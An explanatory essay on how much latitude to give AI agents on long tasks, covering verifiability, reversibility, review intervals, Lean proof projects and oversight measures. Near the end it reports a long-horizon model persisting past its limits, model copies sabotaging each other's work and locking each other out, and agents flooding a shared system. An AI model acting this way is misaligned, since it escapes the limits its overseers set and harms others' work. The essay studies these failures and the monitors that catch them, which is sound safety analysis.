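Tomašev and colleagues would set the length of a task by how well its result can be checked. If nobody can check the result precisely, they recommend dividing the task until the available tests can check each part. This works well for converting addresses but less well for deciding next year's discounts. A program can check what each discount cost last year but not whether customers will stay without it, so part of the task still calls for judgement however finely the manager divides it.

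How the system should respond to a failure depends on whether the damage can be undone. If it can, the system can automatically hand the work to another agent. If it can't and the task is critical, the system should stop at once or call a person. The system can skip these procedures for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because they would take more effort than the task is worth.

Tomašev and colleagues have proposed this framework but not tested it as a whole. It has no rule for weighing one characteristic against another, so it doesn't settle how much latitude to give for a task that is easy to check but impossible to undo.

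Uncertainty is a particularly hard criterion to apply. In Holmström's delegation model, a principal who is less certain should give more discretion, but only because the delegate already knows the answer. With the undocumented database, the agent starts out knowing as little as the manager. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people should step in on uncertain work when something unexpected happens, rather than at fixed checkpoints. That depends on someone noticing the unexpected event, and in the web-search experiment neither the agent nor its monitor was good at recognising halfway through that a run was failing. A manager would be safer keeping some fixed checks as well.

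### Cheap checks allow longer tasks but not longer gaps

In the formula for the review interval, the best interval is shorter for more critical tasks, because losing an hour of work does more harm, and for more uncertain tasks, because errors are usually more frequent.

Verifiability has a less obvious effect, which is that work that takes longer to check should be checked less often. For the agent with an eight-hour horizon, suppose that losing an hour of work is as bad as losing an hour of the manager's time. If a program does the comparison and the manager needs only one minute to read the result, the best interval between checks is 37 minutes of working time, and checks and lost work together add up to about 3 minutes per hour of work. If the manager needs two hours to judge the work, the best interval is nearly seven hours, and the total rises to about 35 minutes per hour of work.

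The manager should therefore check easily verified work more often. The agent should still get more latitude on such work, because the manager can hand over a longer task and leave more choices to the agent without spending much time on it. When software does all the checking, the agent can work for days at a time without human involvement.

### Four long projects with strong checks

In two such projects, Anthropic's agents wrote proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved correctly in a 1995 publication. The agents rewrote the argument in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents took 11 days in the first project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours.

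The company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a run time of 24 days. The table compares these three projects with the Bun translation.

| Project | Run time | What checked the work | What people decided |
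|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 11 days | Lean checked each step, and another program checked the theorem's statement | The goal, some priorities, and a change of platform when early attempts failed |
| Fermat, repeat | 28.7 hours | Lean, and a grader that checked each submission | Which 60 statements to prove, and which earlier results to supply |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Lean | The initial plan, and the direction of the agents |
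| Bun | 11 days | The compiler, the existing tests and separate copies of Claude | What to forbid, how to change the agents' procedure, and when to merge and release |

Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the Fermat proof project, gave the agents only occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. He could leave nearly every other mathematical choice to them because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Nobody could have reviewed the proof by reading it as the agents worked, since its 13 million lines would take almost two working years to read at one line a second. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps marked for later.

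Lean's checks did not make success likely. Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, credits Peng and three colleagues with building it. Because the check was strong, the failed attempts used up computing time but could not produce a false theorem. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from those attempts.

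People also had to make sure that the agents had proved the right theorem, because Lean can check a proof but not whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check, because a mathematician has to read the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones.

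The classification also showed that the plan itself could be wrong. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof that the project had to resolve. For example, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument, and their proof takes another route to avoid it. Agents allowed only to translate the literature line by line would have got stuck there.

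Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, whereas one researcher directed the first Fermat run. We can't tell from the list how many of the 31 gave agents instructions, but the amount of work left for people clearly depends on more than verifiability. A proof checker also can't be used to judge whether a result is worth having. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though he was impressed by what it showed about computer-checked proofs.

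Bun had a weaker check, because tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. 19 faults got past them. Sumner did more of the checking himself. Willison (2026) quotes him describing how, when he found problems, he had Claude change the loop that had produced them. He decided to merge the new code only after a high proportion of the tests were passing.

The release was gradual too. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found signs that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun not yet on general release. Any remaining faults could therefore be found in one product before they reached everyone who uses Bun.

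All four accounts come from the companies that did the work, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. The accounts show that agents can work for days with little supervision when software can check the result, but not how often such projects succeed. Models of the same generation did far worse on METR's open-ended tasks, where people had to judge the results.

### A short action that nobody can undo

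Suppose the customer accounts are now in the new database and the manager wants to free the space the old one takes up. An agent can delete the old tables with one command. A skilled person would need about a minute, which is within even GPT-4's time horizon. If length decided how much latitude to give, this would be one of the safest tasks to delegate.

But the misread discount won't show up for another two months, and correcting the invoices may require the old records. The formula for the review interval can't help here, because it assumes that an error does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. A deleted table is lost whether the manager finds out after a minute or a week, so checking more often wouldn't save it.

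Making the action reversible would be safer than requiring the manager to approve the command, because Anthropic's trial with professional testers suggests that people often approve dangerous commands without noticing. The agent could rename the old tables, and the manager could delete them after the first quarterly invoices have gone out. A mail system could hold the letter to 5,000 customers for an hour before sending it. With these changes, the firm can give the agent more latitude without having to trust it more.

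### How an AI agent differs from an employee

Managers usually give employees more discretion as they prove reliable. This works partly because employees want to keep their jobs or get better ones, which gives them a reason to be careful even with work that nobody will check for months. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. That is a reason to give them less latitude on work that is hard to verify.

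In one way, an agent's record is more useful than an employee's. Copies of the same model are so similar that a hundred past runs are good evidence about the next one, until the developer replaces the model. By contrast, a firm can learn little about its next hire from one employee's record. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents more authority as their records improve, but warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

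An employer is generally liable for damage its employees do at work, as it would be for damage done by an AI agent. But an employee can lose the job, and an outside contractor may have to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents that delegate to each other. These are points where an agent must either take responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money, so taking responsibility is meaningful only if a company has agreed to pay. Otherwise, critical work should go back to a person.

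They also warn against putting a person in the chain just to take the blame. A manager who formally approves a thousand decisions without time to understand any of them is on record as responsible but adds no control.

Memory is a reason to give agents less latitude at first, because an agent may repeat last year's mistake unless someone has saved the lesson in a file that it reads. Once the lesson is saved, every copy of the agent can use it the same day, whereas a manager would have to teach each new employee separately. Agents can therefore be given more latitude on recurring work if someone maintains the file.

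An agent's skills are also less even than a person's. A manager can usually assume that an employee who can do a hard task can also do an easier one in the same field, but that assumption is less safe with agents. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were too fast for people to play, and hard to understand and learn. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. These were mostly older models than those that proved Fermat's theorem, so the comparison isn't exact, but no program could have checked whether the games were fun.

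Uneven skill is a reason to set latitude separately for each kind of work. It also makes long chains of agents riskier. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* lists erratic competence that spreads from one agent to another as one of six main types of failure.

Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, and so the same mistakes. When 30 agents started the game project at once, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing to run jobs on a shared system all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

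Suppose a firm has 50 branches to migrate, and each delegate has a 1% chance of misreading the discount rules. With 50 employees working separately, it should expect a mistake at one branch at most. With 50 copies of an agent, there could be a 1% chance that all 50 branches have the mistake. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the worst case is much worse. The firm should let one copy finish one branch, check the invoices, and only then start the other 49.

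Using copies as reviewers has a similar weakness. As the Gradient Institute argues, reviewers with the same training may agree because they are all wrong in the same way. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses are errors that every copy would miss, about 10% will get past all three.

Different instructions can make copies somewhat more independent. When Anthropic had agents search for security flaws in software, agents assigned to separate parts of the code found 21 flaws. A group that chose its own targets and shared its findings found 266, using about four times as much text. The group still missed 9 of the 21, partly because it looked in different places, so the result doesn't show that the agents judged the same code differently.

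Groups don't reliably combine what their members know either. Anthropic gave four copies of a model partly different facts about a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four pointed to the wrong option. Groups using its best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This favours giving a decision to one well-informed agent over putting it to a vote.

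Speed makes reversibility more important. A fast agent leaves less time to stop a mistake, which is a reason to give it less latitude than an employee when mistakes can't be undone. If they can be undone, speed is a reason to give it more, because redoing the whole migration would take an employee a week but an agent only five hours. The manager could even let three agents try different approaches on copies of the accounts and keep the best result, though using three employees this way would be wasteful.

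### Finishing a long task and staying within limits

Most evidence on long tasks is about whether agents finish them. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, the company reports that a model built for long-running work sometimes persisted in ways that broke its limits, which tests designed for shorter work had not revealed. OpenAI paused access to the model, which only its own staff had been using, and made several changes before restoring limited access:

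- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It argues that tests should match real use in length as well as in kind.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been worse at this on long runs.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let it continue after a false alarm.
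- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

A monitor of this kind can catch problems that approving actions one at a time would miss. For example, a manager might allow an agent to read customers' records and to write reports for outside consultants. Each action is acceptable on its own, but the agent should not copy the records into a report.

OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier sessions with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since restoring access. This evidence is encouraging, but it is limited because OpenAI ran the test itself and didn't report what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and because a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did before.

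Short tests can miss such behaviour. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a limit in each hour it runs. A hundred one-hour tests would have a 90% chance of showing no breach, yet the agent would have a 21% chance of breaking a limit at least once in a ten-day run. The risk would be higher if the agent also remembered its instructions less well as the run went on.

A time horizon measures only whether agents complete their tasks, not this risk, so reliability at a given task length is no evidence that an agent acts within its limits. Greater reliability can even come with more risk, since an agent that keeps trying after a setback will finish more long tasks but also have more chances to do something it shouldn't.

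Greater capability doesn't guarantee restraint either. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested began by sabotaging the other copies' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but Anthropic's most capable models often locked the other copies out first. Anthropic concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily better at cooperating and can take forceful action sooner.

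A principal therefore needs separate evidence about conduct. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how often agents break constraints and how complete their records are, as well as whether they succeed. In Anthropic's repeat of the Fermat proof, Lean checked the mathematics, while a classifier monitored the agents' conduct by examining every command and file edit before it ran. Each agent worked without internet access, and another monitor reviewed its actions afterwards.

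The manager of the database migration could do this on a smaller scale. Comparing last quarter's invoices would show whether the new billing program works, but the totals could match even if the agent had opened personnel files it was told to leave alone. Someone would have to check the access log to find that out.
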